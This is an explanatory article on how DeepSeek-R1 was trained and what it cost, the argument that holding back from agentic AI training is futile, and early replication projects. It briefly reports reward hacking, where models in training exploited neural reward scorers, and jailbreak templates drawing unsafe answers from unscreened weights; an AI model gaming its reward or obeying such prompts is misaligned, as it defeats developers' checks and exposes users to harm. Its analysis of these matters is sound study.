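# DeepSeek-R1 and the argument that holding back from agentic training is futile

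## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025?

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers questions in mathematics, programming and science. The company also published a paper on how it had trained the model. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described the model's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had released four months earlier.

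Many people concluded from the release that if the method is public and cheap, a laboratory or country that declines to train models this way achieves nothing, because others will do it anyway. The argument matters most for agentic training, in which a model earns reward on tasks that take many actions, such as using tools, writing software or browsing. How much the release supports the argument depends first on what DeepSeek made public. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the work, published in Nature in September 2025. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds long appendices.

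### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first phase of training, the network reads passages of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it may produce a solution, a second problem or a forum argument about the first, since all of these follow such problems on the web.

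DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code.

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to predict example answers that people have written or approved. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program checks each final result, such as whether a number is correct or code passes its tests, and the algorithm makes answers like the successful ones more probable. Nobody supplies or scores the intermediate steps. DeepSeek tried scoring steps but gave it up. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate one was right, and they concluded that a model in training would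 learn to exploit any neural network that did the judging.

Many expect outcome-based training to make a model more goal-directed than text prediction does, but this is contested. Text prediction scores a model only on how well it matches what a writer put next, not on any later consequences. Outcome-based training strengthens whatever steps led to reward, including steps no person would have written, so over thousands of updates it selects for behaviour that gets results. It can also select for the wrong results. When DeepSeek rewarded a model with scores from a second network that judged helpfulness, the scores rose while performance on programming problems fell, which researchers call reward hacking. However, a model selected for results within a task need not carry a goal from one task to the next, and a base model already imitates goal-directed writers. R1's lifelike reasoning is weak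 evidence either way, because *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the vivid style mainly to DeepSeek's own engineering and warns readers not to infer autonomous problem-solving from it.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

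The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and used a short template with one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer, but no instructions on how to reason. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of 512. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming problems and 15,000 logic puzzles. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they had no reliable way to check them.

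DeepSeek then scored each answer with fixed rules. A mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and a program had to pass a set of tests. Answers that kept the reasoning inside its markers also received a format reward, which had equal weight. DeepSeek did not use neural networks for scoring at this stage because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

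A raw reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy question nearly every answer earns it. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had described in 2024, therefore compares each answer with the others to the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, leaving the format reward aside, rewards are 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. With only one correct answer in 16, that answer would get about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question pulls hardest. With none correct, every reward equals the mean and the question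 has no effect on the model.

The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model from the version that wrote the answers. A small penalty also discourages drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the newest version of the model every 400 steps. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, usually needs a second network of about the same size to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO does not, which saves memory and computation. The run took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers.

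The method needs a base model that already guesses fairly well. If every guess is wrong, there is "no learning signal whatsoever", Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the Nature paper, told Science News for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. In line with this, DeepSeek's early runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on the researchers' main mathematics test, and the gains came only at 32 billion and above. Size was not the only factor, because a later run on a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics did work.

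The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with numerical answers. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Having the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 86.7%. Human competitors averaged about 38%.

Some of this performance could come from memorization, since old contest problems circulate on the web. DeepSeek drew its mathematics training questions from contests before 2023 and deleted texts that shared a run of ten tokens with the test questions, but the researchers concede that this filter would miss paraphrases. The 2025 contest is a cleaner test because it took place after the training. The finished R1 solved 75% of its problems, against 80% for o1, so recall of old problems cannot explain most of the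 result.

It is less clear what the model learned in between. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as reflection that emerged without instruction. But "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, close to when DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the higher limit may explain part of the change. Kambhampati also objects that training rewards every token of a response that reaches the correct answer, including dead ends, so the reward cannot show that the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer.

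### From R1-Zero to R1 and the smaller models

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within one answer and followed ordinary instructions badly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in four stages.

DeepSeek began by collecting correct R1-Zero answers to several thousand questions. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the results. A round of reinforcement learning followed, much like R1-Zero's but with an added reward for staying in one language. The resulting model generated answers in bulk, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones, added some 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned on the combined set. The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement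 learning. DeepSeek waited until the final 400 to add neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety, because longer exposure to them led to reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), rule-based rewards come first because they build up fragile reasoning skills, and preference scores become workable once those skills are firm.

Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage, which show what the extra work improved. Arena-Hard is a test in which another language model judges open-ended answers.

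| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 53.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| R1, stage 2 | reinforcement learning with fixed rules | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| R1, stage 3 | fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1, finished | reinforcement learning with rules and preference scores | 79.8% | 92.3% |

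R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics and almost the same as o1, which scored 79.2%. The later stages of training mostly made the model pleasant and useful, but did not make it an agent. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests ran too slowly.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead put a Qwen base model of the same size through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, that model scored only 47.0%.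 For a developer with a small model, a strong model's outputs were therefore more useful than the published training method.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and train them further. DeepSeek put the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models online, with code for running them. It released the code and the R1 weights under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification, and invited users in the release note to distil the model. This was a change from DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models, which it had released under its own licence, according to a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* The distilled models are a partial exception to the MIT licensing because they follow the licences of the Qwen and Llama models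 they are based on, according to the model card hosted by the software company Modular.

DeepSeek also published its method, in more detail than leading American developers were then giving for their reasoning models. The papers contain the reward rules, formulas, main settings and a list of approaches that failed.

The training data is not public. In the revised preprint, Guo and colleagues promise the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data at an address given only as "xxx", and in the Nature version they offer only samples. The preprint lists code for running the model among the released material, but no code for training it. An outsider can therefore copy R1, alter it or try the recipe on another base model, but cannot regenerate R1's weights from scratch.

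The missing data also leaves open whether DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI models. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed it had. DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, another referee, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' replication attempts suggested the recipe did not need OpenAI outputs (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

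DeepSeek's own service screens conversations with keyword filters and a second model. People who download the weights get R1 without this screening and have to build their own if they want it. In DeepSeek's tests with 2,232 jailbreak templates (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the screening and 4.3% with it. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, so DeepSeek could not have recalled it.

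### What the training cost

The low cost of DeepSeek's models had led investors to dump technology shares in January 2025, yet the company published no figure for R1 until the Nature paper, as CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The cost table is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It counts hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each:

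| Item | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512. Press accounts sometimes conflated the two runs. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* paired the full $294,000 with the 80-hour run, which cost $82,000 according to DeepSeek's table.

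The base model was a separate expense, which Scientific American puts at about $6 million, some twenty times the total in the table. Outside estimates are much higher, from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. The $294,000 covers chip time for the successful runs at an assumed rental rate. It leaves out salaries, chip purchases, payments to the people who wrote and checked examples, trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, and approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped.

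So the figure is a poor measure of what DeepSeek spent to develop R1. It is closer to what someone else would spend to repeat the final runs, since they could download DeepSeek's V3 model without paying for its training and learn from the paper which experiments to skip. They would still need the questions, the training code and several hundred chips for about twelve days.

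## What exactly does the futility argument claim, and who makes it?

According to the futility argument, declining or slowing a kind of training regardless of what others do (unilateral restraint) achieves nothing, because others will go ahead. The argument is older than R1, but the conclusion many people drew from R1 revived it. Applied to agentic training, it has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence would refute each of them.

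| | Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recipe is public, in enough detail to follow. | Competent teams follow the published description and fail to match its results. |
| 2 | Many developers can afford to reproduce it. | Once staff, failed runs and training tasks are counted, only a handful of companies can pay. |
| 3 | Developers who reproduce it get capable agents. | Their models solve mathematics problems but fail at long tasks with tools, where the best models succeed. |
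| 4 | If one actor holds back, others will train such agents about as soon as it would have. | Others take years longer, or slow down once they can no longer learn from that actor's models. |
| 5 | So one actor's restraint changes nothing that matters. | A short delay, or a change in who trains the first such agents, alters how much harm they do. |

The claims about the recipe, its cost and its results concern what other developers can do. The claim about timing also depends on whether they would want to do it, and it concerns what would happen if a leading developer held back, which nobody has observed. Researchers can measure how long other developers take to match a leader's models, but they usually do so while the leader is still working. If those developers learn from the leader's models, they would take longer without them.

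The timing claim can hold even if the training method is not public. OpenAI had not documented how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek matched it within months. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, an article for the national-security publication Lawfare, Dean Ball (2025) concluded that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". Gaps in DeepSeek's paper would weaken the argument but not defeat it.

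The step from the four premises to the conclusion is less secure. If a developer with a six-month lead stops, the world gets agents six months later and from a different developer. Calling that restraint futile assumes that six more months of safety research are worth little and that both developers are equally careful. Someone who doubts either assumption can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

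### When one laboratory holds back

The argument is easiest to defend for a single laboratory, since its rivals have similar chips, similar staff and the same customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation, and that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". "Nearly" implies a lag, which Amodei does not estimate. His formula also requires computation, so a rival that learns a method from a published paper still needs the chips to use it.

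Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks the technology could kill everyone, accepted much of the case about publication and cost in the month R1 was released. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, he argues that once a base model exists, a reasoning version of it "can quickly and cheaply be created" by a wide variety of developers. He put the extra computation for R1 at $2 million to $3 million, an estimate he got from Claude. That is seven to ten times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported, so the premise about cost was stronger than he assumed.

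Mowshowitz did not think just any company could build such a model. He quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on software and finance, who had suggested that if a model takes about 100 engineers and tens of millions of dollars, ten thousand companies could write a project plan immediately. Mowshowitz replied that a company needs the right 100 engineers, or at least the right five supported by 95 other highly talented ones. Meta had spent far more than DeepSeek and produced less. He guessed that at least 9,900 of the ten thousand companies should not try. He also relayed a complaint that DeepSeek's paper contained almost nothing about its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and checks on which a model trains.

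Mowshowitz's claim about cheap reasoning models applies only once someone has released the weights of a base model. He directs his warning at developers who release weights, because they cannot take them back. A lab that keeps a strong base model private withholds the part that costs most to reproduce, so on his account its decision can still make a difference.

### When one country holds back

If a country restrains all its laboratories, the futility argument can no longer rely on domestic rivals. It then depends on whether developers abroad can keep up, even though they may have fewer chips.

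Amodei argues that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries could and would continue, and he sees no way to persuade them otherwise without a means of enforcement. But his remedy rests on a weaker claim than that restraint is completely futile. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The main remedy here is to deny autocracies chips and the equipment to make them. Amodei expects this to slow them for a few years and give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He calls the result a "slight moderation" of development. The plan makes sense only if a public recipe is not enough for autocracies to keep up, and if a delay of a few years is worth having. Amodei also sees some chance of worldwide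 restraint on AI that helps people make biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism.

Amodei also benefits from the view that his company should continue. Anthropic sells the technology, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Quartz, a business news site, read the essay partly as a positioning statement that presents Anthropic as the one worried company in a gold rush it is helping to lead. Amodei admits that it is somewhat awkward for him to list AI companies among the dangers. His interest is a reason to check his premises against other evidence, although it does not make them false. He has supported laws in California and New York that require transparency from Anthropic itself.

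Ball also believed that governments could still affect the outcome. He thought export controls had never been likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a given test score, but that they could limit how widely China used AI, because serving a model to millions of people takes far more chips than demonstrating it once. Even after the method for training agents is public, a country's lead in chips therefore still matters if the danger comes from millions of copies at work in an economy or an army, though it gives little protection against a single capable agent.

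Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to R1 by saying that any strategy that depends on a lasting American lead is fragile. Mowshowitz agreed, although he did not think China had caught up. He concluded that the United States needed to cooperate with China, but doubted that this was politically feasible. This is an argument for conditional restraint, a commitment to hold back only if named others do the same. The premises of the futility argument can therefore support an agreement as well as a race.

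The broadest statement came from Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. His *DeepSeek Proves It* (2025) says that governments may think they can control open technology, but that once a community has it, it is "like rain. You can't pause or stop it." Zemlin described his view as biased, and his organisation benefits when companies build on open software. His main historical example is Docker, a tool for packaging programs that spread rapidly after 2013. But no government was trying to stop Docker, so its spread is poor evidence about whether governments can stop a technology. Zemlin also says that halting science has never worked in the long run, which leaves open the possibility of delaying it by several years.

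### When researchers favour non-agentic designs

Some researchers would hold back from building agents but still develop other kinds of AI. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. The futility argument against this proposal is that people will build and buy agents anyway because agents work better.

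Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist, made the case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Gwern's first reason is economic. A person has to approve a tool's output, and waiting for that approval limits how fast the whole process can run. If a person's checks take up a share h of the original time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example of automated share trading, a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so the system can never run more than twice as fast.

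The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose checking takes 10% of the time at first and the AI's work takes 90%. Once the AI is nine times as fast, the two take equal time. Removing the checker would then halve the total time, whereas at the start it would have cut it by a tenth. Checkers may also stop being useful. Gwern writes that in chess contests between teams of people and computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

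Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to compute. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, and Gwern says that playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and behave as a tool. The proof depends on the agent having had enough data to learn when acting does not help.

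The economic reason is the stronger of the two for agentic training. Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to attend to and a training program's choice of examples. Base models already make such choices without training on long real-world tasks. Much of his evidence therefore supports flexible computation, but does not show that the most intelligent system must also book flights or run a company's servers. In his proof, he also compares systems only on performance, while a hospital or a bank might accept a slower system that it can control.

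Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. He also notes that the engineer Eric Drexler disagreed, arguing in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. The competition argument would fail if tools did nearly as well as agents on work that people pay for, or if buyers and insurers consistently paid for human control. It also has little force against building a non-agentic system to check agents' plans, since that system does not have to replace the agents.

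People can accept that the market favours agents without accepting that holding back is futile. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want an international halt, and they see commercial pressure as a reason to bind everyone at once.

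### "Achieves nothing" and "makes things worse"

Opponents of restraint often argue that it would be harmful as well as futile. The economist Albert Hirschman separated these objections in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a history of arguments against social reform. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* (Richard Shorten, 2015) sets out Hirschman's three types. The futility objection is that a reform will have no effect on the problem, the perversity objection is that it will make the problem worse, and the jeopardy objection is that it will endanger some earlier gain.

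The claim that others will train agents anyway is an objection from futility. The claim that a careful laboratory's withdrawal would leave the lead to a reckless one, and so increase the risk of disaster, is an objection from perversity. The fear that democracies would lose their military advantage is an objection from jeopardy. Shorten points out that these objections conflict, because a reform without effects cannot endanger anything. Hirschman found the same people using them in the same debate, usually beginning with futility and moving to the others when it failed to persuade. Shorten thinks Hirschman was too quick to assume this was calculated, since people can sincerely hold inconsistent views.

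The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Critics who say restraint achieves nothing must show that events would turn out about the same without it. If they say it makes things worse, they must show that events would turn out differently, and that whoever took the lead would do more damage than the developer that gave it up. A short lag supports the first claim but says little about the second, which depends on how the followers would behave. Amodei makes both claims, writing that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast and that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies to avoid subjugation. If so much depends on who is ahead, a decision by the democracies to stop would have enormous effects, and his real objection is that those effects would be bad.

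Futility is also a weak reason to go ahead. John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, observes that having no important consequences is a much less pressing reason against an action than being certain to have bad ones. A laboratory that believes its restraint would change nothing still needs a reason to train agents, such as the revenue it would otherwise lose, and its argument then depends partly on the size of that loss.

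Hirschman found that progressives argue in similar ways. In Dunn's summary, one of their claims is that it is futile to impede the march of history. Zemlin's comparison with rain is closer to this claim than to the original conservative argument, which was aimed at people trying to change society. Recognising the form of an argument does not refute it. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) finds that evidence sometimes supports such objections, though they are often speculation.

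*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes two different objections in one paragraph. Its author considers banning agents while promoting language models as tools, but doubts that a ban would work because "people are going to make AI agents anyway". The post then raises the possibility of speeding up research on agents as much as possible, out of worry that a delay would create an overhang, a stock of planning ability and computing hardware that would make the first agents more dangerous. This could be true, but it is not a futility argument. If more research can make agents arrive sooner, less research can delay them, and the question becomes whether an earlier or later arrival is safer.

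## How cheaply and completely was the method reproduced?

The futility argument assumes that DeepSeek's recipe is public and that many developers can afford to use it. Both assumptions were tested in early 2025, when several university groups and companies tried to repeat DeepSeek's result. They quickly got reinforcement learning to work on small models and mathematics problems, some for a few thousand dollars. None of these early projects rebuilt R1, and their results depended heavily on the model each one started from.

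### The first weeks

By 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, Pan, Zhang and colleagues had published *TinyZero* (2025), code for a miniature version of the R1-Zero experiment. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check the answer, so the task suits outcome-based reinforcement learning. The example settings run a 3-billion-parameter model on two chips. *TinyZero* made the method easy to try, but results on one kind of puzzle are weak evidence about reasoning in general.

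A day later, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, on 8,000 problems with known answers. The model made eight attempts at each problem and earned reward only for correct final answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its average over five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version averaged 43.8%, after fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples and further training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the base model on worked solutions to the same 8,000 problems, its average fell to 26.5%, so the gain did not come simply from seeing more mathematics.

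Small differences in these scores mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a rise from 16.7% to 33.3% means ten correct answers instead of five. The same group later retrained this base model and got 40% on a single run through the contest, but 24% when they averaged 32 runs.

The Hong Kong researchers had finished many of their experiments before R1 came out, and had arrived at nearly the same method. So had Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, according to the blogger morluto. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning without scoring individual steps. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the company's technical report, gives the model 77.5% on AIME 2024, against 74.4% for OpenAI's o1. (DeepSeek had put o1 at 79.2%, another sign of how much these scores vary.)

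Even if DeepSeek had kept its paper private, the idea would therefore have spread, probably within weeks. It might have spread more slowly without OpenAI, because all three groups published after o1 had shown that long chains of reasoning improve results.

### Matching DeepSeek at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek scored 47% on AIME 2024 by training Qwen2.5-32B, a base model anyone could download, with reinforcement learning alone. Other teams could try for the same score from the same starting point, and two reached it in March.

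The first attempt by a team from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University fell well short. Using GRPO as commonly described, the team got 30%. *DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March, explains how the researchers found the problems and raised the score to 50%:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
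| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace questions that carry no signal | 50% |

Several of these changes fix side effects of the formulas. GRPO's cap usually lets a token's probability rise by at most a fifth in one update, so a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. With this cap, the model soon writes nearly identical answers to a question and stops discovering better ones, so the team raised the upper limit. Questions whose answers are all right or all wrong have no effect on the model under GRPO, so in the last change the team kept drawing questions until each batch contained only those with mixed results.

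The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's January paper had left out critical details, and cited other groups that had run into similar trouble. DeepSeek published a fuller account in Nature six months after they wrote. The January paper evidently showed competent engineers what to do, but not in enough detail to get DeepSeek's result at the first attempt. The researchers closed that gap for everyone eight weeks after the paper appeared, by releasing their training code and 17,000 problems.

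In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached 48.1% from the same base model with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The researchers, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua, dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model and rewarded only correct answers. They put more work into the questions, removing problems that a language model solved too often or never, which left about 129,000. They trained on all of these for 1,100 steps, then for 100 more on about 13,000 that the model still rarely solved. Training on a standard academic set of problems had soon stopped helping. Since two different algorithms led to about the same score, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than a large stock of suitable problems, which DeepSeek had not released. Hu and colleagues published theirs, along with their code, settings and weights.

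They also report needing only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but this does not mean a tenth of the computation, because each step used 8,192 answers, sixteen times as many as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. Their run of about 1,200 steps used nearly 10 million answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

A cheaper run at this size scored much lower. The Hong Kong group trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 problems, using 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, according to the project's code page, *simpleRL reason*. That is about 2,300 chip-hours, or $4,600 at the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The model averaged 27.2% on AIME 2024, up from 4.5% but far below DeepSeek's 47%.

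### Low costs that rested on DeepSeek's work

The best-value result came from Luo, Tan and colleagues, who did not start from a base model. Their DeepScaleR, introduced in early 2025, has only 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, above the 40% of o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released. Training took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100 chips and cost about $4,500.

The team saved computation by starting with a low limit on the length of answers, then raising it to 16,000 tokens and later to 24,000. It estimated that copying DeepSeek's settings, with long answers from the beginning, would have taken at least 70,000 chip-hours even for a model this small. At the same price per hour, that is about $83,000.

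DeepScaleR also started from a model that already scored 28.8%, the smallest of those DeepSeek had distilled from R1. When Hu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model, it reached only 3.5%. The two projects used different data and settings, so the comparison is rough, but most of DeepScaleR's ability clearly came from R1's outputs. The $4,500 covers only the cost of improving a model that DeepSeek had given away.

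Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) is an open attempt to reproduce the whole DeepSeek-R1 process in three steps: recreate the distilled models using R1's outputs, repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and take a base model through all the stages that led to R1. The project finished the first step on 26 May 2025, when it released 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and a way to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them. That model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent in the same comparison. The project's page does not list the other two steps as complete.

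The projects therefore reproduced different parts of DeepSeek's work:

| Project | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero (Pan and colleagues), January | Qwen2.5, 3B | two chips | trained on number puzzles | code |
| SimpleRL (Zeng and colleagues), January | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 16.7% to 33.3% | code |
| DeepScaleR (Luo and colleagues), early 2025 | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 3,800 chip-hours, $4,500 | 28.8% to 43.1% | code, data, weights |
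| *DAPO*, March | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | near 0% to 50% | code, data |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (Hu and colleagues), March | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | reached 48.1% | code, data, weights |
| Open R1 (Hugging Face), May | a 7B Qwen model | 350,000 solutions by R1 | reached 52.7% | code, data, weights |

A 7-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating R1 has the highest score in the table. It scored slightly higher than models more than four times its size that had learned by trial and error, which agrees with DeepSeek's finding about distillation.

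None of the models came close to R1's 79.8%, and none had its range. Their makers trained them mainly on problems with short, checkable answers and mostly skipped the later stages that made R1 a usable assistant. In the headlines of early 2025, "reproduced" meant that the training method worked on other models. Rebuilding R1 would also have required a much larger base model. Larger attempts followed, including *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), which extends R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters, one and a half times the size of DeepSeek's.

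### Whether the training adds ability or draws it out

It is surprising that training on only eight thousand problems can double a score, given that a base model is trained on trillions of tokens. One explanation is that the base model could already solve the problems but rarely did so on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. If this is right, someone with a weak base model gains little from knowing the method.

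Researchers test the explanation with a measure called pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two questions on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. Suppose training then raises the chance to 90% on one question and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@128 falls to 50%. An ordinary test would show a large improvement, although the model can now solve only one of the two questions, however often it tries.

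Some evidence for this view came from DeepSeek itself. In the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, DeepSeek's researchers found that reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k, which suggested that training only reordered answers the model could already give. Yang Yue and colleagues took a similar position in 2025, arguing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that the training does not raise pass@128 on standard mathematics and programming tests.

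The Hong Kong group found the opposite in a different model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied one simple recipe to ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They studied pass@k most closely in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. After training, it outscored its base model by 13 to 30 percentage points at every number of attempts up to 128. Its score on a single attempt eventually passed the base model's score on eight. If training had only made the base model's existing correct answers more likely, the gap should have closed as the number of attempts grew.

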